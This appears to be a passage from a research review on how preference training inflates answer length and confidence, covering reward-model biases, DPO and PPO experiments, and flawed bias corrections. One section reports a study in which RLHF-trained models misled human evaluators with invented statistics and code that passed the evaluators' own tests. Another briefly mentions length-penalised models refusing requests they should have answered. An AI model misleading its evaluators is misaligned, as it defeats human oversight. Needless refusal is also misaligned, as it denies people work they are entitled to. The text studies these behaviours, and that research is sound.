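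Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write either of two answers, and one scores 0.1 higher. By the Bradley-Terry formula, raters would choose that answer 52.5% of the time, which is odds of about 1.1 to 1. If β were 1, the trained model would write the two answers in the same ratio. If β is 0.05, it writes the higher-scoring answer e^(0.1/0.05) = e², or about 7.4, times as often as the other, which is the raters' odds raised to the power of 20.

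The same thing happens across the whole range of lengths. Let *z* be an answer's length, measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average. Assume that *z* follows a normal distribution, is unrelated to quality, and adds 0.1 to the reward per standard deviation. An answer one standard deviation longer than another then wins only 52.5% of otherwise equal comparisons. The starting probability of a length is proportional to e^(−*z*²/2), so with β at 0.05 the best policy's probability is proportional to

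e^(−*z*²/2) × e^(0.1*z*/0.05) = e^(−*z*²/2 + 2*z*)

Apart from a constant factor, this equals e^(−(*z* − 2)²/2), the same bell curve centred on 2 instead of 0, so average length has risen by two standard deviations. If the starting answers averaged 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, the new ones average 300, which is longer than about 98% of the old ones.

The rise stops at two because the penalty grows faster than the reward. Lengthening the average answer by *m* standard deviations adds 0.1*m* to the reward and costs 0.05 × *m*²/2. At *m* = 2 the gain is 0.2 and the cost 0.1, and any further lengthening costs more than it earns. Raters would get little out of the change:

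| β | Rise in average length | How often the new answers beat the old ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 standard deviations | 50.5% |
| 0.1 | 1 standard deviation | 52.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 standard deviations | 55% |

The scale of the reward matters as much as β. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying every reward by some number has the same effect as dividing β by that number. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers identically can therefore produce models that write answers of very different lengths.

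### Where real training departs from the example

Hosking and colleagues found that real raters stop rewarding length once answers become repetitive. A reward model that had learned this pattern would stop the lengthening at some point. But few of the labelled answers it learns from are two standard deviations longer than average, so it may keep giving higher scores to longer answers. Lengths also don't follow a bell curve, since they can't fall below one word and developers set a maximum. Training also usually ends before the language model reaches the best policy.

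The example also assumes that length is unrelated to quality. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which is mainly about models that agree with users too readily, analyses the more realistic case. A trait becomes more common if it is over-represented among the starting model's high-scoring answers, even if the trait itself earns no reward. Training with a reward model that rewarded only completeness would therefore still lengthen answers if complete answers tended to be long, and much of the extra length would be useful.

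By the same analysis, how much training amplifies a preference depends on how much the starting model's behaviour varies. If a model answered every question in exactly 50 words, training could not favour longer answers, because there would be none.

Real training probably falls further short of the formula on quality than on length. If one standard deviation of quality added 0.5 to the reward, the best policy at a β of 0.05 would improve quality by ten standard deviations. No starting model writes answers that good often enough for training to find them, but a model can almost always add another paragraph. *From Lists to Emojis* makes a similar point about formatting, which a model can usually change more easily than it can improve the content.

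### Early experiments with a separate reward model

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement in reward came from length. They started with 7-billion-parameter Llama models, which are small and old by current standards, and trained them on three sets of preference labels with PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. The first set, WebGPT, contains people's judgments of answers to general questions. The second, Stack, contains technical questions, with labels derived from upvotes. For the third, RLCD, a language model wrote a better and a worse reply on request, so no rater was involved.

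| Labels | How often the longer answer won | Average tokens before and after training | Share of the reward gain not explained by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100, then 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 203, then 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59, then 94 | 27% |

For the last column, the researchers grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared the rewards before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, answers of similar length scored hardly any better after training, so almost all of the gain in reward came from writing longer answers.

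The 2% is rough, because few of the new WebGPT answers were as short as the old ones. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the drift penalty, answers averaged 120 tokens and the figure rose to 15%. The method also counts any useful content that came with the extra length as an effect of length. On Stack, the starting answers were already close to the maximum length, so they had less room to grow.

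Converting these increases to standard deviations of answer length lets us compare them with the idealised example. Singhal and colleagues also had the starting model write eight answers to each question and kept the longest, which averaged 141 tokens on WebGPT. If answer lengths are normally distributed, the longest of eight is on average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, so one standard deviation is about 29 tokens. Training added 130 tokens, or about 4.5 standard deviations. The same calculation gives 1.7 for Stack and 0.9 for RLCD.

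Answers grew most on WebGPT, where the labels were least skewed towards longer answers, so that skew can't by itself explain the differences in growth. The reward models explain some of the rest. Across eight answers to the same WebGPT question, the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72, although raters had chosen the longer answer only slightly more than half the time.

The reward models seem to have exaggerated the slight preference for longer answers because length was easy to learn. They learned little from most pairs and gave both answers similar scores. On the few pairs where they scored one answer much higher, it was mostly the longer one, and most of their mistakes on these pairs came when the shorter answer was the preferred one.

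### A reward for length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a simple formula that gave the highest reward to answers of a set length, somewhat longer than the starting average. Model judges compared the results with the starting model's answers:

| How the answers were produced | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with the learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
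| Training with the length formula | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| No training, longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Training with a formula that scored only length worked about as well as training with a reward model fitted to thousands of labels. The researchers acknowledge that the judges may have favoured length too, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers produced longer answers than the length-trained model did (141 tokens against 118), yet those answers lost slightly more often than they won.

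Training for length therefore seems to have improved the answers in some other way. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the drift penalty discouraged repetition, so the model had to add detail to make its answers longer. This supports a link between length and quality, at least for short answers from weak models. It also suggests that much of the usual growth in length was unnecessary, since the learned reward model produced answers almost twice as long on WebGPT and gained two percentage points.

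### Direct training on the labels

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found that DPO lengthened answers even though it trains on the labels without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia, a small open model, on Anthropic's HH-RLHF conversations and on summaries of Reddit posts. The chosen answers were barely longer than the rejected ones, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for the conversations and 37.9 against 35.2 for the summaries. After training, the model's answers were about twice as long on average. As the formula predicts, a smaller β produced longer answers.

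Park and colleagues checked whether DPO's implicit score, which compares an answer's probability before and after training, favoured longer answers. On answers from the dataset, the score had little or no relation to length. On new answers that the trained model wrote, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in the score. The bias mostly appeared on text unlike the labelled examples, so a developer who tested only on held-out pairs from the dataset would have missed it.

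Part of the reason may be that a longer answer has more terms that can raise its implicit score, which is a sum over the answer's tokens. Park and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

To counter this, they built a deduction for each token into DPO. In the idealised example, deducting 0.1 per standard deviation of length would cancel the bonus exactly. On the conversations, the model trained with the deduction wrote answers almost half as long as the ordinary DPO model's, and GPT-4 preferred them more often. Ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass through the data, after which its answers kept getting longer without getting better. However, length deductions can also affect other qualities, including confidence and accuracy.

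### Small length differences in the labels

The main counter-evidence is that length differences in some preference datasets are modest. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, found that chosen answers in HH-RLHF were on average only 2.87 words longer than rejected ones, and that most pairs differed very little in length. Length alone barely helped predict the choice. Their figure agrees with Park and colleagues' gap of 3.9 tokens, since an English word is usually a little more than one token.

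The gap is larger in other datasets, four of which come from *From Lists to Emojis*:

| Dataset | Who chose | Chosen | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | People | 79.6 tokens | 75.7 tokens | 5% |
| Reddit summaries | People | 37.9 tokens | 35.2 tokens | 8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 198 words | 175 words | 13% |
| RLHFlow | A mixture of sources | 167 words | 140 words | 19% |
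| Chatbot Arena | Site visitors | 192 words | 160 words | 20% |
| AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | 325 words | 239 words | 36% |

The small length gap between chosen and rejected answers in HH-RLHF is good evidence that its raters didn't care much about length. It is weaker evidence against amplification, which needs only a small gap. In the idealised example, chosen answers average 0.1 standard deviations longer than rejected ones, yet training lengthens answers by 2 standard deviations.

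For slight preferences, average length rises by roughly the length gap between chosen and rejected answers divided by β, if the starting model wrote both answers in each pair. With the HH-RLHF gap of 3.9 tokens, it would rise by about 39 tokens when β is 0.1 and by about 78 when β is 0.05, which would double the length of a typical answer.

This estimate is in the right range but probably too low. With β at 0.1, the answers from Park and colleagues' model almost doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. If the model's starting answers were about as long as those in the dataset, the preference for length in the labels would account for only about half of that increase.

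### Raters, reward models and training methods

Long answers can come from raters' preferences, from errors in the reward model, or from the way the training algorithm uses the reward, and each cause has a different remedy. New guidelines might change what raters choose, but they can't correct a reward model that gives length more weight than the raters do.

The rewriting experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues distinguishes raters' preferences from reward-model error. Four reward models trained on the same preference labels scored the longer version of an answer higher in 60.1% of pairs on average, while people preferred it in only 33.7%. The human figure excludes ties and split votes, leaving 89 pairs and a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, but the gap is too large to be chance.

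These reward models therefore gave higher scores for added length that people disliked. The people in the experiment hadn't supplied the original labels, so a difference in taste between the two groups could explain some of the gap. But in a sample of the training data, length was about as weakly related to the labels as it was to people's choices in the experiment, so the reward models seem to have learned a stronger bias toward length than the labels contained.

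It takes very few examples to create such an error. For *From Lists to Emojis*, the researchers fitted reward models to about 71,600 pairs of answers, none of which contained a list. They then added pairs in which the two answers had the same content and the one with a list always won. To test the result, they used 200 pairs that differed only in whether the answer had a list:

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | How often the reward model preferred the list |
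|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% |

The smallest addition was only about 100 pairs. These were unusually clear examples, because the two answers differed only in the list and the one with the list won every time. Real labels are much noisier, so 100 ordinary pairs with lists would have a weaker effect. But the result fits Singhal and colleagues' observation that reward models learn most from a small number of easy pairs.

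A similar number of examples can reduce a bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues added 1,000 training pairs in which the originally preferred answer was labeled better than a padded version of the rejected one. After this training, the reward models scored the longer answer higher about 45% of the time instead of 60%, and their scores on a general benchmark hardly changed.

Balancing the labels is less reliable. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. On Stack, the trained model's answers then averaged 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and model judges preferred them to answers from the usual training 57% of the time. On RLCD, the reward model's scores still had a correlation of 0.62 with length after balancing. On WebGPT, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy in predicting raters' choices fell to 52.6%, close to chance,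 so it had apparently learned little apart from length.

### How the training method adds to the bias

To isolate the effect of the training method, *From Lists to Emojis* ran an experiment that used the same reward model, biased towards both lists and bold text, for offline DPO, iterative DPO and PPO. In offline DPO, the starting model answered 60,000 prompts and was then trained on all the scored answers at once. Iterative DPO ran in three rounds of 20,000 prompts, each using fresh answers from the latest model. PPO also trained on fresh answers. Models trained with iterative DPO or PPO produced more lists and bold text than the model trained with offline DPO.

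The researchers attribute this to training the model on its own new answers, which lets it keep getting better at exploiting the reward model. If a slightly more formatted answer scores well, the model starts the next round using more formatting, and its most formatted answers then contain even more.

The drift penalty probably also contributed. The iterative method measured drift from the latest model instead of the original one, so each round could move the model as far as the previous round had. In the idealised example, three such rounds would lengthen answers by six standard deviations instead of two. The penalty's weight started at 0.01 for PPO, compared with 0.1 for DPO. The experiment therefore shows that common training recipes differ in how much they amplify a bias, but not that fresh answers alone cause the difference.

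Training settings also had a large effect on length. On WebGPT, Singhal and colleagues rescaled the rewards during training without changing which of two answers scores higher. This cut the trained model's answers from 230 tokens to 128, and model judges preferred them almost as often (49% against 51%). At least in this case, the developer's settings caused much of the extra length, since the raters' choices had not changed.

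Removing a cue from the labels doesn't always stop training from amplifying it. In *From Lists to Emojis*, a reward model trained without any lists or bold text still led an already well-trained Llama model to use more of both. The analysis in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* suggests that if the Llama model's better answers already tended to contain lists, rewarding better answers would also have produced more lists.

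### Reward models in 2026

Newer reward models don't all favour length. *One Bias After Another* tested five of them on mathematics answers. The concise correct answers averaged 171 words, the incorrect ones 184 and the verbose correct ones 477.

The oldest of the five, which the OpenAssistant project released in 2023, did no better than chance at picking the correct answer when the answers were of similar length. It did much better when the correct answer was verbose, evidently because it favored longer answers. Several newer reward models had the opposite problem and more often chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and the researchers think they overcorrected.

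The same mechanism can shorten answers if the reward model penalises length. In the idealised example, a score that fell by 0.1 per standard deviation of length would make answers two standard deviations shorter. That might suit someone who wants a quick reply, but leaving out a medical warning or steps in a proof is worse than being verbose.

A single measurement can be misleading about whether a reward model favours longer answers. Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the newer models, tended to score longer answers higher on a general benchmark, with a correlation of 0.27, but it penalised verbosity in the mathematics test. The benchmark correlation may have arisen because the longer answers were better on average.

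The remaining effects appear smaller than in 2023. When *One Bias After Another* compared 64 answers to the same everyday request, the absolute correlation between length and score averaged 0.10 across the five reward models. Singhal and colleagues' reward models had correlations of 0.55 to 0.72. The comparison is loose because the prompts and models differ, but the change is large. Even a weak correlation can matter if β is small.

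Reward models can still favor style over what people prefer. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, assembled Arena votes in which the preferred answer was at a disadvantage in style. On average, five reward models scored the preferred answer higher only 33% of the time. The test is deliberately hard because it leaves out votes where style and preference agree, and some of the remaining votes were probably careless. After the researchers reduced the models' reliance on cues such as length and confidence, the average rose to 51%.

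Liu and colleagues then used one of the edited reward models to train two small language models. These models gave less needlessly wordy answers than models trained with the original reward model, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers to be about equal in quality. The original reward model, which isn't among the newest, was therefore still causing some unnecessary verbosity.

### Are current chatbots still verbose?

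These experiments trained small open models, so they can't show how verbose the latest commercial models are. But in the exam-style test described earlier, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same as Claude Sonnet 5 with less than half the text, so at least one 2026 model used many more words than the criteria required. Some of those words may have made the answers clearer or friendlier, which the criteria didn't measure.

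Developers disclose too little for outsiders to tell whether preference training caused a difference in answer length between models. A company can also set answer length through instructions it adds to every conversation. Two models could write equally long answers because one developer chose a fuller style and the other failed to correct a reward model that favors length.

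## Overconfidence after preference training and after length penalties

Developers can deduct reward for every word to stop a model from writing ever longer answers. When Lamparth and colleagues penalized length, a small model gave shorter answers, but it also stated slightly more confidence in them and got fewer trivia questions right. Preference training without the penalty raised neither its confidence nor its error rate. This result complicates the common claim that raters' taste for confident answers makes models overconfident.

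"Overconfident" can mean several things. Suppose a model wrongly names *Panther* as Chris Tucker's first film. It may word the answer assertively, without "I think" or "possibly". It may claim to be 95% sure, when only 60% of the answers it gives at that confidence level are right. Or it may cite an invented interview, which makes a rater more likely to believe the answer. Training can change any of these without changing the others.

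Stated confidence is the easiest form of confidence to check. A model is well calibrated if the answers it calls 80% certain are right 80% of the time. To compute the calibration error, researchers group answers by stated confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. A model that always states 90% and is right 60% of the time has an error of 0.30.

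The AUC measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so confidence assigned at random would score about 0.5.

### Llama 2 against Command

After finding that crowdworkers missed more errors in confident text, Hosking and colleagues asked whether preference training makes models more assertive. They compared each model's average quality and assertiveness scores under each hidden instruction. At the same level of quality, Meta's Llama 2 13B sounded the most assertive. Cohere's Command 52B sounded the least assertive, and the researchers called it the most "humble".

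Both companies had used human preferences. Cohere fine-tuned Command on existing preference scores, while Meta had Llama 2 write new answers during training and rewarded the ones that scored well. Because the comparison is between two ways of using preferences, we can learn little from it about whether using them at all makes a model more assertive.

Hosking and colleagues call the evidence preliminary because the models' training differed in other ways, and they recommend repeating the comparison with equivalent starting models. Command also has four times as many parameters as the other model. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere, whose model, Command, did better in the comparison.

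Llama 2 also followed style instructions more strongly, which may have made it look more assertive overall. When told to sound authoritative about sloe gin, it began "Ah, sloe gin!" and described itself as knowledgeable. Without an instruction about tone, it warned that making the drink at home might be illegal and suggested looking for alternatives.

### Reward models that favour high confidence

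Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, compared two models before and after preference training, which used PPO for one and DPO for the other. Each model answered multiple-choice questions and rated its confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were fairly spread out before preference training and mostly near the top of the scale afterwards.

To find out why, the researchers added random confidence scores to answers from a benchmark of reward models, using 7 to 10 in one copy of each answer and 0 to 3 in the other. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when the answer was the worse one in the benchmark.

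This is good evidence that reward models are biased, but not that raters caused the bias. Preference datasets rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so few raters can have rewarded a score of 9 over a score of 2. The reward models may have generalized from raters' dislike of hedging, or from the fact that confident answers tend to be better.

Leng and colleagues then trained models themselves. They write that ordinary PPO worsened calibration, but in their results for Llama 3 8B, calibration error fell in nine of twelve tests. On school mathematics problems, with reasoning before the answer, the error fell from 0.437 to 0.257 while accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9%. If the model was overconfident at every level of stated confidence, its average confidence equals accuracy plus calibration error, which rose from 98.5% to 99.6%. On that assumption, the model became less overconfident because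 its accuracy rose much more than its confidence.

Ordinary PPO in this study never asked the model to state its confidence, so the reward model had no confidence scores to favour. In another version, a quarter of the single-turn prompts did ask. Llama's calibration error then ended above its starting level in nine of the twelve tests. The difference is clearest on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions:

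| Llama 3 8B, reasoning before answering | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 41.7% | 0.444 | 86% |
| After ordinary PPO | 41.1% | 0.473 | 88% |
| After PPO with requests for confidence | 40.8% | 0.554 | 96% |

A reward model's bias towards stated confidence therefore seems to affect the trained model most when the answers scored during training include confidence statements. The evidence comes only from small models, and for Mistral 7B, ordinary PPO mostly produced tiny changes in both directions.

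One of the researchers' two remedies changes how the reward depends on confidence. It scores the answer without its confidence statement, then applies

adjusted reward = *r* + 2 × (*r* − average) × (*s* − 0.5)

where *r* is the answer's score, the average covers recent answers, and *s* is stated confidence from 0 to 1. Suppose the average is 0.5. An answer that scores 1 gets 1.4 if the model stated 90% confidence and 0.6 if it stated 10%. For an answer that scores 0, the same statements give −0.4 and 0.4, so the model does better by admitting doubt.

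On one multiple-choice test, this remedy cut Llama's calibration error to 0.046, compared with 0.173 after ordinary PPO. But it uses the reward model's score as a stand-in for correctness. If the reward model gives high scores to fluent wrong answers, the remedy rewards the model being trained for expressing confidence in them.

### More convincing without being more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers harder to spot. The models either wrote programs or answered two-option questions about long stories, arguing for the option they chose. The researchers knew which answers were right.

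The evaluators were 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering and 10 students who could program. They had three minutes to judge an answer about a story, with the text available, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own test cases. They earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
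|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model fitted to judgments of this task | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. Less effort by the evaluators can't explain the result, since they used the full three minutes on stories both times and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

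The trained models' wrong arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence more plausible. In one case, an evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of made-up statistics. One trained model's faulty program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's, yet it passed every test the evaluator wrote. Its code was also harder to read, so the evaluator had to rely on those tests.

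When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the model became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the imperfect rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the model to mislead evaluators.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute whether the experiment represents ordinary preference training. They inspected the code and found that it cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the options and the argument, but none of the story.

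Under those conditions, the model could do little except guess and argue well. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, it answered with the same letter about 98% of the time. They then switched to the newer Llama 3.1, let it reason before answering, and gave the full stories to both it and the reward model. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

Cutting the stories again left accuracy close to chance, so the missing text explains most of the difference. But in the rerun of the original setup, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, and this time it did not. The other changes, such as the newer model, must therefore have mattered too.

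The critique covers one of the three settings in detail and doesn't repeat the human evaluation. It reports a less serious fault in the programming task, where roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. It also accepts that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

The measurements of the evaluators remain valid, since people did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, but it is unclear how often normal training would produce such models. A reward model that isn't given the story resembles a rater who doesn't look anything up, so the original setup may be informative about questions that raters can't check. It is a poor guide to tasks where the model has the information it needs and can earn more reward by being right.

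### Overconfidence without raters

Overconfidence can't come only from raters' taste, because training that involves no raters can also increase it. In mathematics, a model can be trained with a program that checks its final answer against the known one. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that models were already overconfident on mathematics and that this kind of training made them more so. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that the AUC got progressively worse as accuracy improved.

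One likely cause is that many tests reward guessing. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point, a guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. If a wrong answer were scored −1, the same guess would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and the model would do better to abstain.

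According to the same paper, models tuned to follow instructions are also significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own rather than the user's. Such a model could sound too sure even if its raters didn't prefer confident answers.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews another explanation, preference collapse, that does involve human preferences. Training a model to match them can concentrate its probability on one answer and make it neglect alternatives that might be right. This affects the probabilities the model assigns to its words, which are generally well calibrated before such training and less so afterwards. Earlier work the paper reviews found that the confidence these models state is better calibrated than those probabilities, though often still too high.

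Preference training can also reduce overconfidence if the labels reward calibration. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes pairs of answers that make the same claims with different levels of confidence. The preferred version is less confident about the wrong claims and more confident about the right ones. Training on these pairs with DPO brought confidence closer to accuracy. Because both answers in a pair made the same claims, the model couldn't fit the labels by changing its claims.

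A model that almost always states high confidence is harder to correct, because training can reward a lower confidence estimate only if the model sometimes produces one. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) identifies this problem in models that reason before answering. Its method first trains the model to use a wider range of confidence levels, then applies reinforcement learning. This improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

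### Shorter answers and fewer correct ones

For the length-penalty experiment, Lamparth and colleagues used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model, and a much-used type of reward model from Skywork. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers, and training made the ones that scored above the group's average more likely. The reward for an answer was

reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

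with λ (lambda) set to 0, 4 or 8. At the strongest setting, an extra 50 tokens cost four points. The researchers trained four models at each setting with different random seeds, then tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA, where the model has to supply the answer itself. For each trivia answer, the model also stated the probability that it was right.

| | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
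|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

With the strongest length penalty, the model's confidence exceeded its trivia accuracy by 43 percentage points, up from 24 without a penalty. Most of this increase in overconfidence came from lower accuracy, which fell 15 points, while confidence rose 4.

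The lower AUC matters because simple rescaling could not fix it. A developer could subtract 43 points from every stated probability to make average confidence match accuracy, but the answers would still rank in the same order of confidence, so the AUC would not change.

Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging because hedges take extra words. Reward models also tend to score hedged answers lower, so a model that stops hedging gets both a smaller length penalty and a higher score. This could explain the rise in confidence, but leaving out "I'm not sure" doesn't by itself make answers less accurate. The researchers think it unlikely that the penalized models refused more trivia questions, which could have lowered accuracy, but they didn't measure this. They also didn't test directly whether the reward model gave the new answers higher scores for stating confidence.

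The size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain. With λ at 8, the 95% confidence interval for trivia accuracy runs from 29% to 52%, so the drop could be anywhere from slight to severe. The changes at λ = 4 were borderline or not statistically significant. The experiment also used only one starting model, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

Without the length penalty, confidence, trivia accuracy and AUC all stayed close to their starting levels. This is evidence against the claim that preference training always inflates confidence. But training lasted only 600 steps, and Meta had already tuned the starting model to follow instructions. That model was already 81% confident and 56% accurate, so earlier training may have made it overconfident.

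A length penalty doesn't always make a model more confident. Lamparth and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Miao and colleagues that penalized length in three other models. The remaining problem was excessive caution, as the models refused requests they should have answered. The study gave examples but didn't compare refusals with those of a model trained without the penalty, so it doesn't establish that the penalty caused them.

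### Why a fixed set of answers can't show the shift

Developers often test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. They check that its scores no longer rise with length and that it still prefers the better answers. Subtracting the right amount for length guarantees that the first check passes. But training produces new answers, and their confidence depends on how length and confidence are correlated in the writing of the model being trained.

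The idealised example of amplification can show this with a second cue. Suppose one standard deviation of length and one of confidence each add 0.1 to the reward, and β, the weight on the drift penalty, is 0.05. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between length and confidence in the starting model's answers. Training then raises average confidence by

(0.1 + 0.1 × ρ) / 0.05 standard deviations

The second term appears because a reward for length also favours whatever tends to accompany length. Correcting the reward model for length removes that term, which leaves a rise of 0.1/0.05 = 2:

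| In the starting model, longer answers are | Rise in confidence before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| less confident (ρ = −0.5) | 1 | 2 |
| equally confident (ρ = 0) | 2 | 2 |
| more confident (ρ = 0.5) | 3 | 2 |

In the first row, the reward for length had limited the rise in confidence because longer answers contained more hedging, so removing that reward doubles the rise. In the last row, removing it reduces overconfidence. The fixed test gives identical results in all three cases because it uses the same answers and scores whichever model the developer trains next.

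Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four starting models with identical results on the fixed set. After training, the correction works cleanly for one model, works with a side effect for the second, replaces one bias with another in the third, and overcorrects in the fourth, making its answers worse. Adding more answers to the fixed set, or even knowing the true quality of each one, can't distinguish these outcomes.

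They also tested a published correction by Huang and colleagues (2025), which estimates how scores vary with length and subtracts the effect. Across a whole set of answers, the average strength of the correlation between score and length in five reward models fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But reward models are used to choose between answers to the same prompt, and among those the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. When one of the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem, the correction lowered its accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

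The method from *One Bias After Another* did better, improving the answers chosen by four of the five reward models for everyday requests. That paper and this comparison share three authors, so an independent test would be useful.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing the corrected reward model by using it in a short training run, or to pick the best of many new answers, and comparing the results with those from the uncorrected model. Researchers should report whether true quality improved and whether length, confidence and sycophancy (agreeing with users too readily) changed, even if the correction didn't target all of these cues. They should repeat the test with at least two unrelated starting models.

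The recommendations also include reporting the spread of the reward model's scores before and after the correction. A correction that shrinks all score differences acts like a larger β, so the language model changes less, which a developer could mistake for the removal of a bias.

### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for reducing biases in preference training, many of them aimed at length. None reported enough to establish that it had removed a bias without strengthening another:

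| What the evidence showed | Methods |
|---|---|
| Quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality improved after training or selection, but too few other cues were measured | 12 |
| No measurement that isolated the correction's effect on the quality of new answers | 13 |

The first row includes two methods whose failures appeared only in the researchers' own tests, including the one from *One Bias After Another*. The row also includes the length penalty that Park and colleagues added to DPO. The penalty worked well on conversations, but on Reddit summaries, at one setting of β, it lowered the win rate from about 56% to about 45%. Park and colleagues called the drop statistically insignificant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant. Each result came from a single training run, so neither calculation accounts for variation between runs.

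The other 25 methods haven't been shown to fail, and some may work as intended. But none of the 30 studies measured the resulting model's confidence, even though hedges are among the easiest words to cut. Lamparth and colleagues found the change in their own models' confidence with only 1,000 trivia questions, asking for a probability with each answer.
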